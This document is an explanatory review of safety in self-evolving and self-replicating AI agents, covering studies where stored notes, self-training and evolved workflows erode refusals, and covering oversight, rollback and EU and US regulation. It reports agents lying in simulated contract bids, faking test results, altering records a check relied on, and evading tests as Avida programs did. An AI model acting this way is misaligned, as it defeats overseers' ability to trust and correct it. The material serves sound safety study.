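|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cleanup | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After the first cleanup | about 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After the second cleanup | about 2 | 50 | 96% |

The cleanups greatly reduce the total number of agents, but repeating them will only hold the resistant ones at about 50. If one of the 50 acquires a slightly better way to hide, their number will start to grow. The instruction can help an agent survive without stating survival as a goal. It might only tell the agent to keep backups in several places, which a careful programmer could have written for good reasons.

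The two sides draw different conclusions from this. Müller and colleagues expect an efficient self-copying system to eventually divert resources that people need, and note that even the simple rabies virus manipulates its hosts. Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, with no truly catastrophic outcome. That record is only partly reassuring, because people designed those viruses. Some can alter their own code to avoid detection, but *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that the ones that spread in the 1980s did not evolve, so defenders have little experience with computer viruses that adapt through selection.

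How to act under this uncertainty depends partly on values. Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since that range includes the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology, citing countries that used more fossil fuel because they feared nuclear power. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to forbid.

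### Which systems meet which conditions

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest assessing each system instead of relying on the general argument. They list five properties to look for: whether the system can create copies or new instances by itself; whether changes to its prompts, memory, code or weights persist; whether it can produce variation; what selection pressures act on it; and what access it has to the outside world. The table applies most of this list to systems already mentioned.

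| System | Copies itself without people | Passes on changes | What decides which versions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | Yes, inside the simulation | Yes | Speed of copying and competition for memory |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, a fixed program starts each new version | Yes | Mainly coding benchmarks |
| Downloadable models | No, people copy them | Yes, when people retrain or merge them | Choices of many users and developers |
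| Agents in self-copying experiments | Yes | Possibly, if an agent changes before it copies itself | The researchers, who control the experiment |

Only Tierra has copying, inheritance, variation and selection without human involvement, and it has no access to the outside world. Rana and Singh also mention Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. It has variation and keeps its changes, but it is a single agent rather than a population.

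Some of the missing conditions are easier to supply than others. Inheritance is already routine, because copying a file copies every change in it, and language models supply plenty of variation. For survival alone to select among AI agents, they would also have to obtain and keep their own computing power, and some would have to be better at this than others. An agent could obtain and keep computing power by stealing it or by earning money honestly and paying for it.

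## What happens to safety and predictability as agents change

Agents that revise their own notes, tools and prompts can become less safe even when they don't compete to survive. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, meaning self-evolution that departs from what people intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested four parts of an agent (memory, weights, tools and workflow) and found misevolution in all of them. None of these experiments used a genetic algorithm. The workflow experiment came closest, because a search program scored many versions and built on the good ones. In the others, a single agent changed through stored experience, new tools or further training.

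### Stored experience

In the memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds working on real software problems and writing down strategies from its earlier attempts. Shao and colleagues then sent it 160 requests for malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of them when its prompt left out the strategies and 54.4% when its prompt included them. Adding the strategies also raised the number of requests it carried out from 1 to 33. In the remaining 40 cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor produced what the request asked for.

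The model's weights stayed the same, so something in the longer prompt caused the change. The cause could have been the content of the strategies or just the extra text, since the experiment didn't include an equally long prompt about something else for comparison.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, made that comparison on other agents, which saved notes only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded.

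| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Equally long extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Extra text alone added at most 3 percentage points, while the notes added between 5 and 16. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to finish a task but never when to decline one. The more notes an agent retrieved, the more often it complied. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Storing refusals as well limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

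In some cases, the agent was originally safe only because it lacked the skill to complete harmful tasks. In a simulated household, 18% to 39% of the cases that became unsafe did so mainly because the notes helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks it had been failing.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this study. It tested agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. Each agent alternated between malicious tasks, written to simulate an attacker, and related harmless ones. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its saved skills. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of them they did harm in the new session. But when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

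After the learning, Zhao and colleagues sent harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues sent harmless ones. Together, the two studies suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, but seldom makes it do harm that nobody asked for. The evidence that such unrequested harm is rare is mixed, because when Mao and colleagues looked more closely at two of the combinations, they found harm in 16% of the final tasks even with no malicious tasks beforehand. The rate rose to 35% after three malicious tasks and 41% after nine.

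An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which an agent saves the interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves them whenever a new case looks similar.

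This test used a single agent and ten questions, so each answer moved the result by ten percentage points. Shao and colleagues also ran a broader test with 40 handwritten cases, each including a history of past actions and their ratings. The agents gave no unsafe answers without the histories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. This shows that models will follow a misleading history, but because people wrote the histories, it doesn't show how often agents would build one themselves. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that biased user feedback makes the effect of a contaminated memory worse over time.

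### Self-training

Absolute-Zero is a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks, tries to solve them, and adjusts its weights based on the results of running the code. Shao and colleagues found that every Absolute-Zero model they tested became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They tested two models every ten steps for 200 steps, and both became steadily less safe. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer from tasks based on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

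However, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning on math and coding problems kept models as safe as before or made them safer on five sets of harmful requests. They also derived a limit on how much such training can change safety:

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)|/E(w), where w = exp(g/β)

For each way a model can answer a request, s is the chance that the answer is safe and g is the chance that it earns the reward. β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, and E is an average over that model's answers. The right-hand side has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with ways of answering in place of versions. If careful and careless answers earn the reward equally often, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If half the answers are careful with w = 1 and half are careless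 with w = 1.5, the careful share falls from 50% to 40%.

The theorem describes ideal training, and real training can also change how a model handles requests it was never trained on. Absolute-Zero also used automatically checked answers, so a checkable reward doesn't guarantee safety. The important difference may be that the models in the study by Cho and colleagues trained on fixed problems, while Absolute-Zero models wrote their own. But the studies also used different training methods and safety tests, so they don't show whether this difference matters.

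Some reported declines in safety may be due to chance. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), self-training seemed to lower a model's refusal rate by ten points, but the test had too few questions to support that conclusion. If a model consistently refuses 80% of harmful requests and researchers test it twice, each time on a new random set of 40, the second refusal rate will be at least ten points lower about one time in six. This kind of chance variation can't explain the results for Absolute-Zero, because one of its safety tests had more than 21,000 questions. The 45-point fall in the memory experiment, measured on 160 requests, is also far too large to explain this way.

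### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested how safely agents reuse their own tools by giving them pairs of similar tasks. An agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, which had a hidden security risk. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases, the tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. The study had no comparison group that built a new tool for every task, so the 65.5% figure doesn't show how much of the risk came from reuse.

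In the workflow experiment, a tree search spent 20 rounds improving the steps an agent follows when it writes code, which were scored only on ordinary programming problems. The share of malicious requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final workflow, which looked harmless, the agent wrote three separate answers, and a last step combined them or picked the best. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one.

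Making three attempts at each request could explain much of the fall. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step chose a refusal only when all three attempts were refusals, the workflow would refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of requests. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so other parts of the workflow probably contributed. Still, an agent can become much less safe even if its model is no more likely to do harm on any single attempt.

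### Instruction files that agents edit themselves

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants with editable files like those in OpenClaw. The assistants worked with a fictional user's e-mail, calendar, finances and health records. Some could edit the files that state their policies and procedures, some could change how they handled memory, and others could create tools. The assistants first did ordinary tasks and revised themselves after feedback. The researchers then prevented further changes and compared them with assistants that had started out identical but never changed.

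The researchers used a search program to look for tests that only the changed assistants would fail. On the final set of tests, the changed assistants failed 316 of 720 for reasons that an AI judge traced to their own earlier edits, while the unchanged assistants failed none. Choosing tests this way exaggerates the difference, so counting every test that the search tried gives a fairer comparison.

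| Result on 3,435 tests | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Both assistants failed | 591 |
| Only the changed assistant failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged assistant failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The changed assistants failed 32% of these tests, and the unchanged ones failed 24%. The gap may be even smaller in ordinary use, because the search kept rewriting tests to bring out the difference. The changes also helped the assistants complete more tasks, raising the share completed on the final tests from 36% to 47%.

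Assistants that edited their policy files failed 39% of the final tests. Often an assistant had turned a request about one task into a rule containing words such as "always" or "all future", and the new rule took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the file. For example, after a manager complains that one order was delayed, a purchasing assistant might write "always complete the order without waiting for a reply", a rule that would also apply to orders that need approval.

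### Deception under competition

An agent that competes for work may learn to lie about its abilities. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for simulated contracts. Each bidder had information on its true abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o had access to everything and counted false claims. After a session, each agent reviewed the outcome and rewrote its instructions once. The ranges below cover all six models when they had not been told whether deception was allowed.

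| Measure | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, but the agents already lied in most sessions before they changed anything, and the revision made the lies more frequent. They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. A single revision by individual agents can't test that claim, because it involves no population or inheritance.

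In another condition, the researchers steered the agents toward honest strategies, and some still won most of their contracts. The researchers concluded that honesty can win with enough rhetorical effort. But by their own measure, two of these "honest" models made more than five false claims per session, while agents without such guidance made fewer than four. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well an honest bidder would do.

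### Gaming the score

A process that selects changes by a measure keeps whatever raises that measure. The purchasing assistant's recorded savings rise when it gets a real discount, but also when it asks suppliers to move delivery fees to a separate invoice that the bookkeeping doesn't count. Suppose one in 100 proposed changes is a trick like this. A manager who reads 20 proposals has an 18% chance of seeing at least one, while a search that tries 300 has a 95% chance of producing at least one. If the trick raises recorded savings more than any real improvement does, the search will select it.

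The computer scientist Douglas Lenat met this problem around 1980 with Eurisko, a program that looked for new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. Each heuristic had a worth, which Eurisko raised when the heuristic helped to discover something valuable. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the maximum worth. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could edit Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat made a small part of the program that they could not edit.

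Putting the test outside the editable part doesn't always solve the problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with Avida, the system of self-copying programs. Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speed stayed level for a while and then began to rise again, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

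Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could copy itself faster than its rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main environment and deleting any program that became faster than its ancestors. Programs that happened to behave differently in the test left more descendants, though they had no goals and no knowledge of the test.

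*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a similar failure in a system that edits its own code. Its agents sometimes produced fake results for software tests they had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this and used an automatic check to score its attempts. One version got a perfect score by changing the records the check relied on, which hid the fault without fixing it. It could do this because the agent's own code produced those records, even though the check itself did not change.

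### Will two runs end alike?

Selection makes some results repeatable but leaves others to chance. If the purchasing assistant's six lines evolved twice from the same starting population, both runs would probably keep the three useful lines and drop the harmful one. But if the neutral lines about gifts and greetings each start in half the versions and drift independently, the two runs will match on both lines only about one time in four. Someone who has seen the first run can predict how much the second assistant will save, but not whether it will report gifts.

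Experiments have also produced both predictable and unpredictable results. When Zaroual and colleagues evolved market prompts, selection made behavior more regular, and the prompts reliably settled on stable strategies. But three runs of the single-island search for a constitution ended with very different scores, and Kanagawa and Doya's populations all evolved a reward for food but differed in how they rewarded movement.

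Self-training can vary just as much. Xu and colleagues counted how many problems a model lost the ability to solve for each one it gained. Runs of one method that differed only in their random seed gave ratios from 0.55 to 1.53, so one run suggested a net gain and another a net loss. Three runs of a different method all collapsed, but at different times.

Small differences can also affect what an agent writes down. Das and colleagues found that an assistant given the same sequence of tasks could save a risky rule in one run, a different rule in another and nothing in a third. Two customers who start with the same assistant and make the same requests could therefore end up with different policies.

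### Does today's safety test cover tomorrow's agent?

A safety test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, a customer-service agent showed no decline in five rounds of testing before one rating changed its behavior. If each weekly revision has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, an assistant that passes a test capable of catching every such fault today has a 41% chance of having one a year later.

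How quickly an old test result becomes misleading depends on how the agent changes. In the self-training runs, safety fell gradually, so regular tests would have revealed the trend. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the damage from stored notes came early and then persisted, so a test before the agent had any notes would have missed nearly all of it. There was no warning in the customer-service agent's earlier scores.

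A version can also pass because the test doesn't trigger its fault. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, one combination wrote very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them in the final session, so it did no harm there. The skills were still in its library, and a differently worded request might have retrieved one.

If a repeated test decides which versions survive, selection favors any version that passes, including one that behaves well only under test conditions, as in Avida. The descendants' scores can stay the same or improve while their behavior in use gets worse.

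### Can people read a change and foresee its effect?

Some dangerous edits are obvious, such as "always complete the order without waiting for a reply", but many harmful changes are harder to spot. Mao and colleagues had an AI judge rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, and the average for every combination was between 3 and 4.2 on a five-point scale. In the study by Das and colleagues, one tool still included a function for removing private details, but the function no longer ran unless the assistant asked for it.

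Sometimes no single piece of text causes the problem. Each note in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was harmless, but the risk grew as an agent retrieved more of them. The workflow that nearly eliminated refusals contained only sensible steps. A reader also could not have guessed that "SOLUTION" would be Promptbreeder's best math prompt.

Even a clear rule can have unexpected effects in new circumstances. Someone reading the evolved constitution for the public goods game could have predicted that agents would keep contributing every token, but could not have foreseen the harm without knowing that contributing would later destroy value.

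## Keeping oversight of a system that keeps changing

People who can't predict the effect of a change can still prevent it, test it or undo it. They can do this when they decide which parts the agent may edit, when a program scores a new version, when the acceptance rule admits that version, and after it has started work.

### What may change

The purchasing assistant's software stops it from editing the line in its prompt that states the spending limit. The assistant may still fail to follow that line, especially if it has written itself a conflicting rule, as the assistants did in the study by Das and colleagues. A payment system that rejects every order over $5,000 works whatever the prompt contains. Permissions are therefore safer in software outside the agent than in a protected line of the prompt. A goal such as "buy what the staff need" is harder to protect this way, because no program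 can check whether each order meets it.

Lin and colleagues point out that when an agent can rewrite the code that contains its safeguards, the safeguards become part of what the search optimizes. If an approval check delays orders and the score rewards speed, removing the check raises the score. Safeguards also have to cover every route by which changes arrive. When Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent designed for self-evolution, its security scanner blocked one of 40 attacks made through its self-improvement process.

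*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, recommends that an agent be allowed to read its rules but have no write access to the credentials that enforce them, the audit log or the recovery records. One design in the survey sets a ceiling on the agent's authority when a user first grants a permission. The agent's authority may shrink later, but no evidence that the agent produces can raise the ceiling. The design includes a proof that the agent's authority never exceeds the ceiling. The proof assumes, among other things, that a monitor checks every action and judges its effects correctly, and it doesn't show where to set the ceiling.

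The scoring test and the data it reads need the same protection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's safety check failed because it relied on records that the agent's own code produced. The test should therefore calculate the purchasing assistant's savings from bank statements and suppliers' invoices, never from the assistant's log.

Fixed parts also preserve mistakes. The evolved constitution in the public goods game kept requiring contributions after they had begun to destroy value, and a badly chosen score would persist in the same way. People need to be able to revise the fixed part without giving the agent that ability.

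### What counts as success

Adding safety to a score that ignores it may help, depending on how safety is combined with the existing measure. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a savings score and a safety score, both out of 100. The safety score is the percentage of risky test orders for which it asked a manager first.

| Version | Savings | Safety | 0.7 × savings + 0.3 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
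| Current | 70 | 99 | 78.7 |
| Proposed | 80 | 90 | 83.0 |

The weighted sum accepts the proposed version, even though that version skips the manager ten times as often. A veto that requires a safety score of at least 98 rejects it, however much it saves. Raising the weight on safety to 53% would also reject this version, but a larger gain in savings could then make up for the same loss of safety.

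Chen and colleagues recommend the same order, first checking whether a change meets conditions on permissions, privacy, budget and reversibility, and only then ranking the remaining candidates by usefulness. The business-rule filter in LinkedIn's customer support system works similarly. However, such checks protect only the properties that someone has thought to test.

Another option is to treat safety as a second objective alongside savings, and keep every version that no other version beats on both. The search would keep both versions in the table, because neither beats the other on both objectives. People could then see the trade-off, and careful versions would remain available as parents. But this rule would also keep a version with a safety score of 20 if it had the highest savings, so this approach needs a minimum safety score as well, and somebody still has to decide which version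 to use.

The comparison should be with a fixed standard, because a rule that compares each version only with the previous one can permit a long decline. If every accepted change may lower the safety score by one point, 20 changes can take it from 99 to 79. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift:

BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

Here b(A₀) is the original agent's list of decisions on a fixed set of safety questions, b(Aₜ) is the present agent's list, and d is a preselected measure of the distance between the two lists. If d is the share of decisions that differ, an agent that now decides 14 of 200 questions differently has a drift of 7%. The measure counts changes whether they make the agent more or less careful, so people still have to look at the 14 answers.

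Chen and colleagues also propose measuring how much of an agent's "negative evidence" the process uses. This evidence includes correct refusals, failures, corrections and near misses. If an agent had 50 such experiences and consulted only ten when choosing its changes, its coverage would be 20%. Low coverage would help explain why the notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments never described when to decline a task. These measures are proposals, and nobody has shown that an agent that scores well on them stays safe.

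### What is admitted

A version that scores well during the search should also pass a held-out test, made of questions the search has never used. Suppose a version must get at least 98 of 100 safety questions right. A version that would get 95% of all possible questions right has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the search produces 20 such versions and each is tested on a new random set of questions, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Requiring a second pass on another 100 unseen questions lowers that chance to 25%. If the results of the held-out test start to guide the search, the test is no longer held out, and people need to write new questions.

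Held-out questions don't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently when it does. Models' outputs sometimes mention that they may be in a test, and any approval step based on tests assumes that a version will behave the same way afterwards. A version that is careful only when a situation looks like a test would pass the held-out questions as easily as the original ones. The search would then keep it, much as selection in Avida kept programs that behaved differently under test.

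A limited trial on real work avoids part of this problem, because the model runs under normal conditions. The company might give a new version a small share of its orders and watch what happens. But such a trial can cause real harm, and rare faults take many orders to find. If 300 orders pass without an incident, people can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. If an agent changes 100 times a day, testing every change this way would take 30,000 orders a day. Testing the changes in batches requires fewer orders but makes it harder to find the change responsible for a fault.

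People can also approve every text diff before it takes effect. At 100 changes a day and three minutes per diff, this takes five hours a day. Checking each change against the rest of the prompt and rerunning a few cases might bring that to ten minutes per diff, or almost 17 hours a day, which is work for two people. A program could instead choose the ten riskiest changes for people to read. The table assumes that one change in 100 is harmful, that a careful reader catches 90% of harmful changes, and that the program passes on 80% of harmful changes.

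| Method | Reading time per day | Harmful changes admitted per year |
|---|---|---|
| People read all 100 changes | 16.7 hours | about 37 |
| People read the ten that a program selects | 1.7 hours | about 102 |

The 90% is probably generous, given how legitimate the unsafe steps looked to the AI judge in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. Diffs also show only one change at a time, so they can't reveal a risk that comes from many individually harmless notes together. Chen and colleagues describe a checker that compares each new skill with the agent's existing skills and blocks it if the combination would be harmful. The checker can't deal with anything the agent produced before the check.

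Replacing the human reader with a model saves time but adds another way to fail. In a study that Chen and colleagues review, automatic reviewers identified an action as high-risk but approved it. The approval was reasonable given the information they had, because the software around the model had presented text from an outside source as the user's explicit wish. A gate therefore needs information about where an instruction came from and what its source had the right to permit.

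AuthMem-Bench, another test in the survey, examines agents that turn conversations into notes. These agents can easily lose the difference between "the manager approved this" and "a supplier mentioned that this is approved". When the system labeled each note with its source's authority and checked the label before acting, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases. Describing the source in ordinary prose helped less. The labels did not visibly reduce the agent's completion of authorized tasks, which was 40.0% with them and 39.7% without.

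### Lineage and rollback

If a bad change gets through, people need to find out when it happened and what came from it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Autogenesis*, describe a protocol for keeping such records. (They are a different team from the one behind Hyperagents.) The protocol registers every prompt, agent, tool, environment and memory as a separate resource. Each has a marker that is 1 if evolution may change it and 0 if not. Resources can't modify themselves, and every change has to go through an interface that saves a new version. In the main form of the protocol, one turn of the loop has five steps:

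1. *Reflect* reads the record of the agent's work and suggests causes for its failures.
2. *Select* picks the resources to change and writes specific proposals.
3. *Improve* applies the proposals to make a candidate.
4. *Evaluate* scores the candidate against the objective and a set of safety conditions.
5. *Commit* accepts the candidate or restores the previous version.

Each saved version is a permanent snapshot, and a lineage records which version it came from. An operator can return to any version or start a new branch from it. Zhang and colleagues call the result "safe-by-construction". The protocol makes changes traceable, but its safety still depends on how well people write the conditions in the fourth step. The paper's five benchmarks cover science questions, competition math, research tasks and programming. The good results on them show that a system can keep careful records and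 still improve, but they give little evidence of how many unsafe changes the protocol would stop.

Lineage records let people look for later versions that inherited a fault, and there may be many. If every version leaves two descendants a week, a fault that people discover after six weeks could already be in 126 later versions. Restoring the version from before the fault would discard six weeks of useful changes, and it wouldn't cancel any orders the assistant had placed. Some automatic methods of undoing changes don't check for unsafe ones. The success-story algorithm, for example, restores an earlier policy when the rate of reward falls, so it would keep an unsafe change that increased reward.

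An unsafe instruction can also spread from one part of the agent to another. Suppose the purchasing assistant mistakenly notes that Supplier K's orders don't need approval. It uses the note to write a "quick reorder" skill, then shares the skill with the assistant in another office. If an operator finds the mistake and deletes the note, both copies of the skill remain. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, 80% of attacks that worked through skills persisted after the researchers deleted the records the skills came from. Those records were malicious, but an honest mistake can spread the same way.

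Chen and colleagues found that most of the research covers what agents store, retrieve and do in the moment. There is little evidence on repairing descendants, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes changing. One reason is that a repair is harder to demonstrate than an attack. A single example can show that an attack works, but showing that a repair works requires checking every place where the instruction might still be active. *SafeEvolve*, a defense that Mao and colleagues tested, partly addresses the problem by narrowing unsafe skills and retiring the ones that cause trouble. Agents did not retrieve retired skills again, but the tests did not check every other file or agent that might have inherited the instructions.

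Chen and colleagues suggest isolating a suspect item and recording its lineage before anyone deletes it, because deleting it can destroy the evidence of where it spread. The operator should then list all known descendants, repair and test them, and state which parts of the system nobody could inspect. For the purchasing assistant, this would mean checking its own skill library and the other office's, and running a test order with Supplier K on each.

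### Repairing an agent that has become less safe

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies on the agents whose safety had declined in their experiments. For agents with memories, they added an instruction to treat past experience as reference material and to decide independently. For the workflow that wrote three answers and combined them, they gave the last step an instruction to pay attention to safety.

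| What had changed | Measure | Originally | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Histories of past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each remedy recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself did no better. It raised the model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

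A warning worked better when agents had to decide whether to adopt a tool from outside. Shao and colleagues made 371 test cases by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Without a warning, the most careful model refused 7.28% of the time. When the prompt told it to assess the project first and refuse if it was unsafe, it refused 69.0% of the time, and another model went from 2.70% to 68.5%. Both models still let through almost a third of the malicious projects. The figures don't show how many harmless projects the agents would have refused.

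The tests of tools and memories aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that it is easier to keep a harmful change out than to counteract it later. All the prompt-based remedies are also vulnerable in an agent that edits its own prompt. If a sentence about independent judgment slightly lowers the score, selection can remove it like any other sentence, so it would have to be in the fixed part of the prompt.

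### Controlling which agents multiply

If agents could form a population that copies itself, oversight also has to cover reproduction. Müller and colleagues propose controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and reshaping the selection pressures on AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main demand is "absolute and complete" centralized human control over reproduction, because partial control selects for whatever escapes it.

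*Robot Evolution* had already suggested a similar plan for robots, in which they would reproduce only in a central facility. The facility could limit how many it makes per day, test each one before release and stop production with a kill switch. This is easier to enforce for robots than for software, because a robot needs parts and a factory, while an agent's prompt and code are files that anyone can copy in seconds. People have also already downloaded many models. But a copied agent needs computing power to run, so controlling access to computing power is more practical than preventing copying.

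Rana and Singh turn the general proposals into requirements an inspector could check. An agent should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant should have a digital signature that its operator can revoke, and developers should keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, reward models and combinations of model weights. They also want shutdown tests under conditions that differ from training. A revoked signature stops an agent only on machines that check signatures, so these measures work best against accidental spread and on services that cooperate.

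Overseers can reshape selection without stopping reproduction. For example, an online store that ranks AI assistants by user ratings gives an advantage to assistants that flatter users. If the store listed only assistants that had passed an outside test for honesty, flattery that the test could detect would no longer help an assistant spread. The choice of test would then matter as much as it does in a laboratory search, and developers would have a strong incentive to find gaps in the test.

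### Changes described in advance

The European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines AI systems to include those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit decisions, education and medical devices. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the requirements, and repeat it after a substantial modification.

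Under *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, adds that the assessment must have covered the change. It says that a new operating system or software architecture may require another assessment, and that a new intended purpose requires one.

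These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July, partly because technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. If an agent makes a small edit to itself every week, it may be hard to say when the edits add up to a significant design change.

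Even when people make the changes, it can be unclear which ones count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the system to judge employees for promotion, with new data and a new video feature, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if it retrains the system on the past year's applications, or only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

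CERRE also shows how a change can comply with the plan and still cause problems in another system. In its example, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Another vendor's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its software under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system has not been changed, but it now receives scores on a different scale from those its makers tested it with, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

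General-purpose agents often have no original assessment to compare a change with. CERRE describes an agent with access to a company's systems that starts doing work in a high-risk area on its own initiative. The Act makes a company responsible as a provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but in this case nobody decided to change the purpose. The purchasing assistant would probably be outside the high-risk category today. If its revisions led it to rank job applicants for the purchasing department, the company might have a high-risk system without knowing it.

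The United States has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, which compares American, European and Korean regulation, notes that regulators designed their rules for products with fixed performance. In 2022 Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

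A plan might allow software that finds lung nodules to retrain on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 95% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans. Updates may be automatic, but the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The device should also keep its intended use.

Whether an open-ended search can meet such a requirement depends on how detailed the description must be. When the purchasing assistant could only switch six lines on or off, the company could have listed and tested every possible prompt in advance. Once a language model can write new sentences, nobody can list every possible prompt. The system for search tasks, for example, ended up redefining the assistant's job as finding an exact phrase, which is far from anything its designers would have described.

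A provider could describe limits instead: which files may change, which permissions stay fixed, and which tests every version must pass. Autogenesis's markers and safety conditions would supply much of that description. But "any wording that passes the test" describes how changes are accepted, and both the Act and the FDA's guidance seem to call for a description of the changes themselves. Accepting the procedure alone would also make oversight depend entirely on the tests, even for models that can recognize them.

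The safer way to comply is to let the search run during development, freeze the best version, and have people assess that version before release. This keeps the benefits of the search but gives up continuous adaptation. An assistant that revised itself every week would need up to 52 assessments a year, so its provider would probably release a new version a few times a year and leave it unchanged in between.
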